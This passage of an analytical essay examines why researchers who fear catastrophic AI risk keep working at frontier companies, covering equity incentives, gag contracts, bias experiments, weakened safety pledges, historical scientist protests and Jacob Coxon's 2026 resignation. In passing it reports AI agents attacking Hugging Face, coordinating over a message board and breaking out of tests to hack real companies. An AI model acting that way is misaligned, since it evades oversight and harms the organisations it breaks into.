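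There is less recent evidence. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group behind the survey ran it again in 2024 but had still not published the results in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey from this autumn in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The difference between this result and the earlier 35% doesn't measure how much opinion has changed, because the older question was about the pace of all AI progress and didn't offer stopping as an answer. The events of 2026 would explain a big change, however.

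For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to an interview in August and September 2025, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier companies, the group most relevant here, and four had left one. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

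Competition can apparently give companies a reason for both secrecy and haste. In twelve interviews, researchers expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves to avoid helping competitors. In ten, they expected financial pressure to push companies into releasing them. One start-up founder pointed out that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that investors want to see revenue growing.

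The interviewers asked about the future of AI and how to govern it, not about participants' reasons for staying in their jobs. The best evidence of those reasons is still what individual employees say, and several of them plainly don't doubt the danger. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic have said so publicly. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In the resignation post that Zeteo reprinted, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. This is one man's account, but if he is right, public statements understate the worry. Doubt about the danger probably explains why most AI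 researchers carry on, but it doesn't explain why these people do.

### What the shares are worth

Frontier AI companies pay their researchers largely in shares, which may soon be easy to sell. Anthropic has filed to go public, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to list at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Staff usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell, so during that time they have a strong reason to want no bad news about their company.

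Some people think that money can't distort anyone's judgement about extinction, because the rich would die as well. An example with invented numbers shows why it can. Suppose that Ruth, the pretraining researcher, holds $10 million in shares. Her company could delay its next model, which would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points and the value of the company by 5%. The delay would cost Ruth $500,000. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, and at that rate a 0.1-point cut in her own risk of dying is worth

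0.001 × $13,000,000 = $13,000.

If Ruth cared only about herself, she would oppose the delay, even though she believed in the danger. For eight billion people, the same delay would save eight million lives on average.

Ruth cares about other people, so she would presumably give up the money if someone put the choice to her like that. But nobody will, because her colleagues will ask instead whether the evidence for the 0.1 points is good enough to justify a delay. That evidence will never be very good, so half a million dollars could easily affect her opinion of it.

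Giving the money away only partly removes the financial pressure. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, so plain greed is a poor explanation of what they do. But someone who plans to spend her shares on malaria nets or AI safety still wants those shares to be worth a lot, and can feel good about wanting it.

Some people do leave despite the financial pressure to stay. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, writes that Coxon gave up stock options when he left Anthropic. Winnerman's account of Coxon's career doesn't match Coxon's own, so this detail needs some caution. Anyone who leaves a company early also loses the shares they haven't yet earned. Still, leaving in protest weeks before a stock market listing is expensive.

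### Contracts that kept people quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take away shares that people had already earned. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused, believing it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

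Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. That July, it said it was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns.

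Such terms probably damaged the judgement of people who stayed more than that of people who left. Someone deciding whether to remain at OpenAI in 2023 could read everything its enthusiasts wrote, but heard little from the colleagues who had been worried enough to leave. From that evidence, she might reasonably have concluded that the company was in decent shape.

### Who joins and who stays

The average level of worry in a company can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The average is about 20%. If the three most worried resign, the average among the other seven is under 8%. A newcomer who bases her estimate on her colleagues' views will settle on a much lower figure than she would have before the resignations.

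Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left first, and Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of advanced AI had left that year. Some moved to Anthropic, where the process works partly in reverse because its reputation attracts worried people. But people who think building AI is indefensible don't apply, so even a company full of worried staff consists mostly of people who have found a reason to build it anyway.

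Agreement among a company's staff is weak evidence that they are right. If 500 Anthropic researchers all think that Anthropic does more good than harm, that is partly because people who disagreed work somewhere else. The same is true of organisations that campaign against AI companies, which rarely employ anyone who approves of those companies.

### Experiments on convenient beliefs

Psychologists and economists have shown that people sometimes avoid learning things that would oblige them to behave better. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the even split.

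Other participants faced the same choice between $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know what the stranger would get. The $6 option was equally likely to hurt the stranger, as before, or to be better for both of them. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the $6 option did hurt the stranger, 63% took it, compared with 26% when everyone could see the consequences. So quite a few people who looked generous in the first version had only been unwilling to be *knowingly* selfish.

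That experiment was small, but many others have repeated it. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of experiments with more than 6,500 participants. They found that 40% avoided the information when they could, and that the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by about 16 percentage points.

An older experiment is closer to the position of a worried AI researcher, who can hardly avoid hearing about the risk but still has to interpret what she hears. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the injured plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for a close guess. When people knew their roles before they read the papers, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600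 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

Both sides had the same papers and a reason to be accurate. Knowing which side they were on seems to have changed how they read the evidence, probably without their noticing. If the same thing happens in AI, it matters a lot whether a researcher formed her view of the danger before or after she took the job. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith had both thought about AI risk for years before they joined a frontier company. Kokotajlo resigned, and Carlsmith is still fairly gloomy. This is what the experiment would lead us to expect, though two cases can't prove it.

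None of this shows how many AI researchers deceive themselves. The participants played for a few dollars in a single session, while AI staff make decisions over years, among colleagues who argue with them. Dana's participants could learn the truth by clicking a button, but AI researchers have no such easy way to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Many safety researchers also spend their careers looking for bad news about their own company's models rather than avoiding it. The bias can also favor believing in catastrophe, because a researcher who has resigned in front of 100 million people or written a book predicting doom would find it awkward to change his mind.

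### The dispute over Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who objects to safety jobs at frontier companies, has made the most detailed case that good intentions became distorted. He says Dario Amodei and the colleagues who led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and then founded or advised Anthropic, acted as "moderate accelerationists", speeding up AI while giving safety as the reason.

Much of his evidence comes from Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. In 2019 Microsoft was about to give the company a supercomputer with ten thousand chips, when a few dozen was a lot for training one model. Amodei wanted to use all of them on GPT-3. Some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible and then hold it back, so that careful people would have a lead and time to use it. But the decision about release wasn't his, and in June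 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers. Rivals began to pay attention.

Ellen thinks the founders then repeated the mistake at Anthropic. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it, which was a real sacrifice. A year later, a leaked pitch to investors described plans for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Ellen also rejects the defence that someone else would have done it anyway. Google had invented the transformer, yet by Hao's account its leaders wouldn't pay for one giant language model until ChatGPT frightened them.

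One critic of Ellen conceded that releasing GPT-3 had sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety. But the critic thought the early start was good on balance, because starting later with better chips would have meant a more sudden jump in ability. Ellen replied that the boom had itself led companies to make far more chips, though he admitted he didn't know how to model all this. The critic accepted the point about chips but still thought an early start made later progress more gradual.

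Another reply came from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round and gives much of his money to AI safety. He thought the founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, and had turned to people like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, they saw the danger of commercial pressure from the start. Anthropic has since taken billions from Amazon and Google.

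A third critic argued that nobody who does any safety work at all should feel guilty, because by his figures the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and less than $0.2 billion on AI safety. That is a decent defense of an ordinary safety researcher, but not of the people Ellen was writing about, because scaling laws and GPT-3 affected how everyone else spent their hundreds of billions.

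Ellen himself says his account isn't balanced. He is persuasive about effects, because the plan to build quickly and release slowly depended on people the planners didn't control. He has less evidence about motives. The founders gave up senior jobs at OpenAI when they lost confidence in its leaders, which people who would believe anything to stay employed wouldn't do. But they have concluded several times that building the next model was the responsible choice, and that conclusion deserves extra suspicion because it suits them so well.

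### What happened to the promises

A company's commitments are easier to check than its motives, because there are two texts to compare.

| Commitment | Original | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on what OpenAI's investors can earn | 2019: at most 100 times their money, for the first investors | 2025: no limit |
| OpenAI's mission, in its tax filings | Until 2023: AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to make a profit | 2024: to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
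| OpenAI's computing power for safety | 2023: 20% of what it had secured so far, over four years, for aligning superintelligence | 2024: at least 20%, for safety work across the company |
| Anthropic's next level of safeguards | 2023: define each level before building a model that needs the one below | 2024: no such requirement |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | 2026: delay if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

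OpenAI's oldest promise about racing, in its 2018 charter, is to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In 2023 Altman still listed this clause among the company's protections against bad incentives. By late 2026 serious forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers within about a year, possibly at Anthropic, and OpenAI was still competing. It hasn't clearly broken its promise, because the wording lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, which makes a clear breach nearly impossible.

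OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest example of competitive pressure, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. Altman said in May 2025 that capping profits had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Investors wanted ordinary shares, and without their money OpenAI couldn't buy enough chips to compete. Shareholders also stood to gain from lifting the cap.

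OpenAI had planned to go further and end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final arrangement in October 2025, the nonprofit held about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its board, and directors had to consider only the mission when deciding on safety. The nonprofit's control probably outlasted the cap because state officials could defend that control in court, while the cap was a promise to the public that OpenAI could withdraw.

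The missing word "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's charter had used almost the same wording without it since 2018. Someone may only have been tidying the text. The phrase about not needing to make a profit had also become hard to say sincerely.

OpenAI promised the computing power in July 2023, when it set up a safety team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI closed the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. In August 2024, Altman restated the commitment in broader terms that could cover almost anything that makes a product safer, such as filters for rude answers. Products and safety research need the same scarce chips, so competition is a likely cause of the team's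 shortage. But Sutskever had also voted to fire Altman in November 2023, which may have hurt the team's requests even without competition.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote competition into its safety rules. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company said, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first check that the danger had really changed and say so publicly. The policy is candid, but it means that the least careful developer can cause OpenAI to lower its standards too.

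Anthropic's changes have more varied causes. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by how dangerous they were, and the company promised to define the fourth level before it built a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards but had not fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson pointed out that Anthropic had changed the system in October 2024, so that the levels now described safeguards instead of models. This explanation is fairly reasonable, even if it sounds like an excuse. Nobody had written such a policy before, and some of Anthropic's 2023 guesses were bound to be wrong.

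The February 2026 revision mattered much more. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It replaced this with a narrower promise to delay, along with regular public reports on risk, some outside review, and a list of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that it thought no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

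The reason about tests concerns learning, and it would have applied even if Anthropic had no rivals. But it doesn't support the change Anthropic made, because a careful company has more reason to stop if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Kaplan's reason concerns competition, and is what the model of racing teams would predict. Yet Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it kept the promise only until doing so might have required a sacrifice. People had joined the company, and defended it to their friends, partly because of that promise.

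Still, a promise is worth little if the company won't keep it, and there is some value in the company saying so. The new reports also give outsiders more to criticise. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and found that the company had been slow to notice how much AI was speeding up its research. That review would have been harder to write without the new reports.

One way to tell whether a company is trapped by competition or making excuses is to see what it does when a rule would bind its competitors too. Anthropic's record is mixed. The California bill of 2024 would have applied to every large developer, and Anthropic lobbied to remove the state's power to punish companies for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew what good precautions were. That may have been right, but it wasn't an argument about being undercut by a rival. After lawmakers weakened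 the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. By 2026 he was asking for compulsory tests and a joint slowdown, and Anthropic delayed a training run soon after its main rivals said they favoured slowing down. A company that was only making excuses would have had little reason to do that just after publishing its accounts.

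## What researchers can do, and what it has achieved

Someone who thinks her company is doing harm can leave it, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these *exit* and *voice* in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He got the idea in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their customers. Hirschman thought competition had made the railways less likely to improve, because the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained, had switched to lorries.

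An AI company can lose its most worried staff in the same way, as OpenAI did in 2024. But being able to leave can also make staff complaints more effective, since managers pay more attention to someone who might quit.

Hirschman saw that leaving works differently when the harm reaches everyone. A railway customer who switches to lorries escapes the bad service, but a researcher who quits an AI company is in as much danger from AI as before, so quitting protects her only if it changes what somebody else does. Hirschman thought people in this position should consider leaving in protest and fighting from outside. He was writing during the Vietnam War, when American officials who privately opposed the war hardly ever resigned over it. An official could always tell himself that the policy would be even worse without him. That argument sounded better as the policy got worse, so someone who relied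 on it might never leave.

### What a researcher can do

A researcher's least dramatic option is to choose her work carefully. She can turn down a job in pretraining and take one in security, or ask to move when her team starts on something she objects to. She gives up little by doing this, but if she refuses quietly, the company fills the post and nobody else learns why she didn't want it.

Before she starts, she can also write down what would make her leave. The motorcycle lawsuit experiment suggests this could help, because people judged the evidence more fairly before they knew which side they were on. The conditions have to be specific enough for a friend outside the company to check. "I'll leave if they become reckless" is too vague, because her idea of what counts as reckless may change while she works there.

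Suppose a researcher joined Anthropic in 2024 and wrote to a friend that she would leave if the company gave up its promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a much narrower one. She might have found the company's reasons convincing and stayed, perhaps rightly. But she would have had to explain her decision to her friend, whereas a colleague who had written nothing could have ignored the change.

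Inside the company, a researcher can take her objections to her managers or the board. This is the best way to fix a mistake that the leaders would also want to fix, but it can be risky when they don't agree that it is a mistake. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he said his memo to the board about weak security was a large part of the reason. OpenAI denied that and said he had shared confidential information.

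Whistleblowing means giving outsiders information that the company is keeping from them, such as that it reported a failed safety test as a pass. It is less useful when the danger is already public, for example because the company's chief executive writes essays about it.

Researchers can also act together, either by signing a statement or by refusing to work. Joint refusal largely gets around the replacement argument. Say that a company has 300 researchers who can train its best models, and that it can replace any one of them with someone 90% as good. If one person leaves, the company loses a tenth of a researcher, or about 0.03% of its capacity. Now suppose that 150 leave together and the company can find only 30 replacements. It is left with

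150 + 30 × 0.9 = 177

researchers' worth of work, a loss of 41%. Each person who left has had about eight times as much effect as the one who left alone. (These numbers are invented, and they would be less impressive if the 150 all went to a rival.)

Most people would rather not be the first to leave. One solution is a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to stop work only if, say, 149 others do too. Nobody has to risk a career by protesting alone, and the company can see how many people are prepared to leave before any of them has.

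### Three earlier attempts at restraint

Scientists have tried most of these things before. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb. He left the American project at Los Alamos in December 1944, after learning that Germany had given up. By most accounts he was the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience, and the work continued without him. The authorities asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

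In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and put off thinking about its use until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide what happened to their work.

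Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to persuade the government instead. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, had joined on the condition that he could give his views on the bomb's use to someone at the top of the government, an early example of setting terms in advance. In June 1945 he and six colleagues warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed first showing the bomb to the world over a desert or a barren island. Franck took their report to Washington but couldn't see the Secretary of War. Days later, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

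In July, Leo Szilard and 69 others at Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, didn't pass the petition on to the Secretary of War's office until August 1, when Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and the president probably never saw it. A poll of 150 scientists at the laboratory suggests that the signers weren't unusual. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily, while 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough that some people thought it described the bombing of Hiroshima.

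The scientists failed for several reasons. The government was at war and made the decision itself, and secrecy stopped them from appealing to the public or even circulating the petition freely at Los Alamos. They also spoke up late. The army had needed them badly in 1943, but by July 1945 they had nearly finished the bombs. They did much better after the war, when they could speak openly. They helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large say over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission.

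The biologists who paused research on recombinant DNA acted much earlier. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium related to one that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment. As far as anyone knows, everyone did. Participants at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 then agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

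It helped that the pause was short and had an obvious end, so a biologist could keep to it for a few months without giving up her career. The field was also small, and most of it depended on public grants. After the National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of its funding in 1976, researchers who ignored them risked losing their grants. Berg himself doubted that the method would work everywhere, and wrote in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once company scientists dominate a field.

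In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped when she understood the danger. The group recommended that nobody fund such work unless strong evidence showed it was safe.

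This request was easy to accept. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules for medicines without one. The first country to make one would have had a germ that could kill its own people. Researchers have given up very little so far by holding back, which is probably why the restraint has held. Nobody knows whether it would last if a mirror cell became easy to make and very profitable.

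AI researchers are in a worse position than the biologists were. Their companies already earn billions from the technology, rivals are only months behind, and no single funder can cut everyone off. But unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they can resign without a cover story, tell millions of people why, and get a job elsewhere the next day. Their employers still need them, although that may not last if AI takes over much more of the research.

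### Staff protests at AI companies

Google's staff staged the best-known early protest, and it succeeded. In 2018 they learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse video from drones. About 4,000 of them signed a letter that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

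The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and Maven grew. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work, citing global competition over AI. The protest changed what Google did for about seven years, which gave anyone who objected to taking part in the work what they wanted. But it didn't prevent the work, and it doesn't seem to have held back military AI much.

It also helped that Maven was a small contract, reportedly worth at least $9 million at the start. Google and Amazon's cloud computing deal with Israel, Project Nimbus, was worth $1.2 billion. When Google employees held sit-ins against it in April 2024, the company fired about 50 people and kept the deal.

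The staff of OpenAI had far more power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman without properly explaining why, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back and the board resigned. Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so the board could have ended up in charge of an almost empty company.

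This shows that a frontier company's researchers can overrule its board, but it is weaker evidence that they could slow the company down. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk, so they had a financial reason to support Altman as well as loyalty to him. Researchers who refused to train the next model would threaten the value of their own shares, and a rival that hired them would probably want them to train one there.

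In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's competitors, signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits. The signers thought the government was using each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. The letter was a sensible response to the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rival's staff would resist has less reason to expect the rival to take the contract.

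The result was mixed. The government broke with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement included both limits, and it tightened the wording after critics called the terms too loose. Altman conceded he had rushed the deal. Pressure from staff may have helped improve the terms, but OpenAI's customers were also complaining.

### The right to warn

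In June 2024, soon after the row over OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them about AI was legal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting dangers to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed.

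California put part of this into law with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and inform their directors every quarter.

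The protection is narrower than the signers wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Ruth might have to rely on weaker general laws. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not posts on social media. The European Commission also opened an anonymous channel for reports about AI companies in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

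These laws help most when someone knows something alarming that the company is keeping quiet. That doesn't seem to be what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in May, but perhaps nobody understood what it meant. If so, nobody would have thought to report it through an anonymous channel.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining research, nearly all of it at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes very well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because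 they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

If he is right, the two companies need different remedies. Better arguments about the danger might change minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where people already accept them. Only a change in what rivals do, or in what Anthropic's staff believe about rivals, could make much difference there. But his account of OpenAI is perhaps too simple. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing ahead at all costs "absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

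Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and he didn't accuse it of faking its safety work. He expected it to come under pressure to compromise, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes made it easier to justify pressing on. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he revealed no secret test or document. He objected to a decision that Anthropic makes openly, and called entering the last stage of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

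Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that the researcher hadn't told people what to do about the risk. This is only partly fair. The researcher offered little to worried readers who don't work in AI, but he did write that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American companies to slow down more realistic, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also directly challenged the replacement argument by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

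The resignation cost him money. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he had just accused that company of not taking the danger seriously. He could have waited two months, kept some of his Anthropic shares and posted the same warning, so it is hard to dismiss the warning as marketing, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the risk.

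Evan Hubinger replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, stressing that he spoke only for himself, pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of tests and hacked into real companies. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Nolan observed that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people still working at the company confirmed part of what Coxon said.

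The replies from Coxon's colleagues probably made the warning much harder to ignore. A company can suggest that someone who left after four months never understood how it worked, but it can't easily say that about the head of its alignment science team. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave his colleagues an occasion to use their voice, which made his exit more credible. The Next Web treated the exchange as evidence of a trap rather than of hypocrisy, since Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether fear of a worse rival was reason enough to stay.

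Others were less sympathetic. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Newport's reaction shows how candour can hurt the people who stay. If someone says publicly that her company's product might kill everyone, people may ask why she still works there, a question that colleagues who keep quiet don't have to answer.

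### What the resignation caused

Politicians reacted within days. On September 9, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and members were soon begging the Speaker to keep the House in session. On September 12, the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown.

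Much of this had started before the researcher posted anything, so his resignation cannot have caused all of it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI says it will slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity risks |
| Early September | Sanders proposes a ban on superintelligence |
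| September 6 | Pachocki writes that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 9 | Hubinger and Marks support his warning |
| September 10 | News breaks that senators from both parties may introduce a safety bill the following week |
| September 12 | Chief executives call for a slowdown |
| September 15 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill |

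Sanders's proposal clearly wasn't a response to Coxon's resignation, because The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions it as part of the background. Gold (2026) described a safety bill on September 10 in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, but that can't have owed much to Coxon either, since senators from two parties rarely agree on a text in the two days that had passed since he resigned. The idea of slowing down was also already spreading among AI companies' leaders. Two days before the resignation, Sloan (2026) remarked in *Pacing consensus* on the agreement forming in the industry "even at its heights".

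Coxon's effect on the chief executives' call for a slowdown is harder to judge. Amodei, whose essay set off the call, said he changed his mind because AI had been improving much faster since the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He didn't give Coxon as a reason, though a chief executive might not want to credit a former employee who had just accused him of gambling with people's lives. But the essay ran to 3,800 words and contained a three-step plan, so he had probably been thinking about it for more than four days. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought it wasn't necessarily a direct response. The uproar may have affected when Amodei published the essay, and it may have made rivals more willing to agree with him in public.

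An earlier resignation gives a rough idea of what a warning could achieve without the events of the summer. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving. It got about a million views in two days, and no comparable political reaction followed. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was less senior than Sharma, but he wrote more plainly, his colleagues backed him, and his readers had recently heard about AI agents breaking into a real company. Congress was also two months from an election in which AI was already an issue. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

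The attack in July also helped cause Coxon's resignation. He told Axios that the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident, and that he quit partly because models were becoming harder to monitor. So the attack and the resignation were not independent reasons for what happened in September. A fair guess is that he got voters and politicians talking about a worry that was already growing among insiders, some weeks sooner than they otherwise would have.

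The attention didn't quickly lead to legislation. Six days after the resignation, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement among lawmakers. A day later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described Hawley and Blumenthal still asking congressional leaders for a vote. At the end of the month, the White House produced the voluntary accord. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and OpenAI had told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

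## What companies can do, and what they have done

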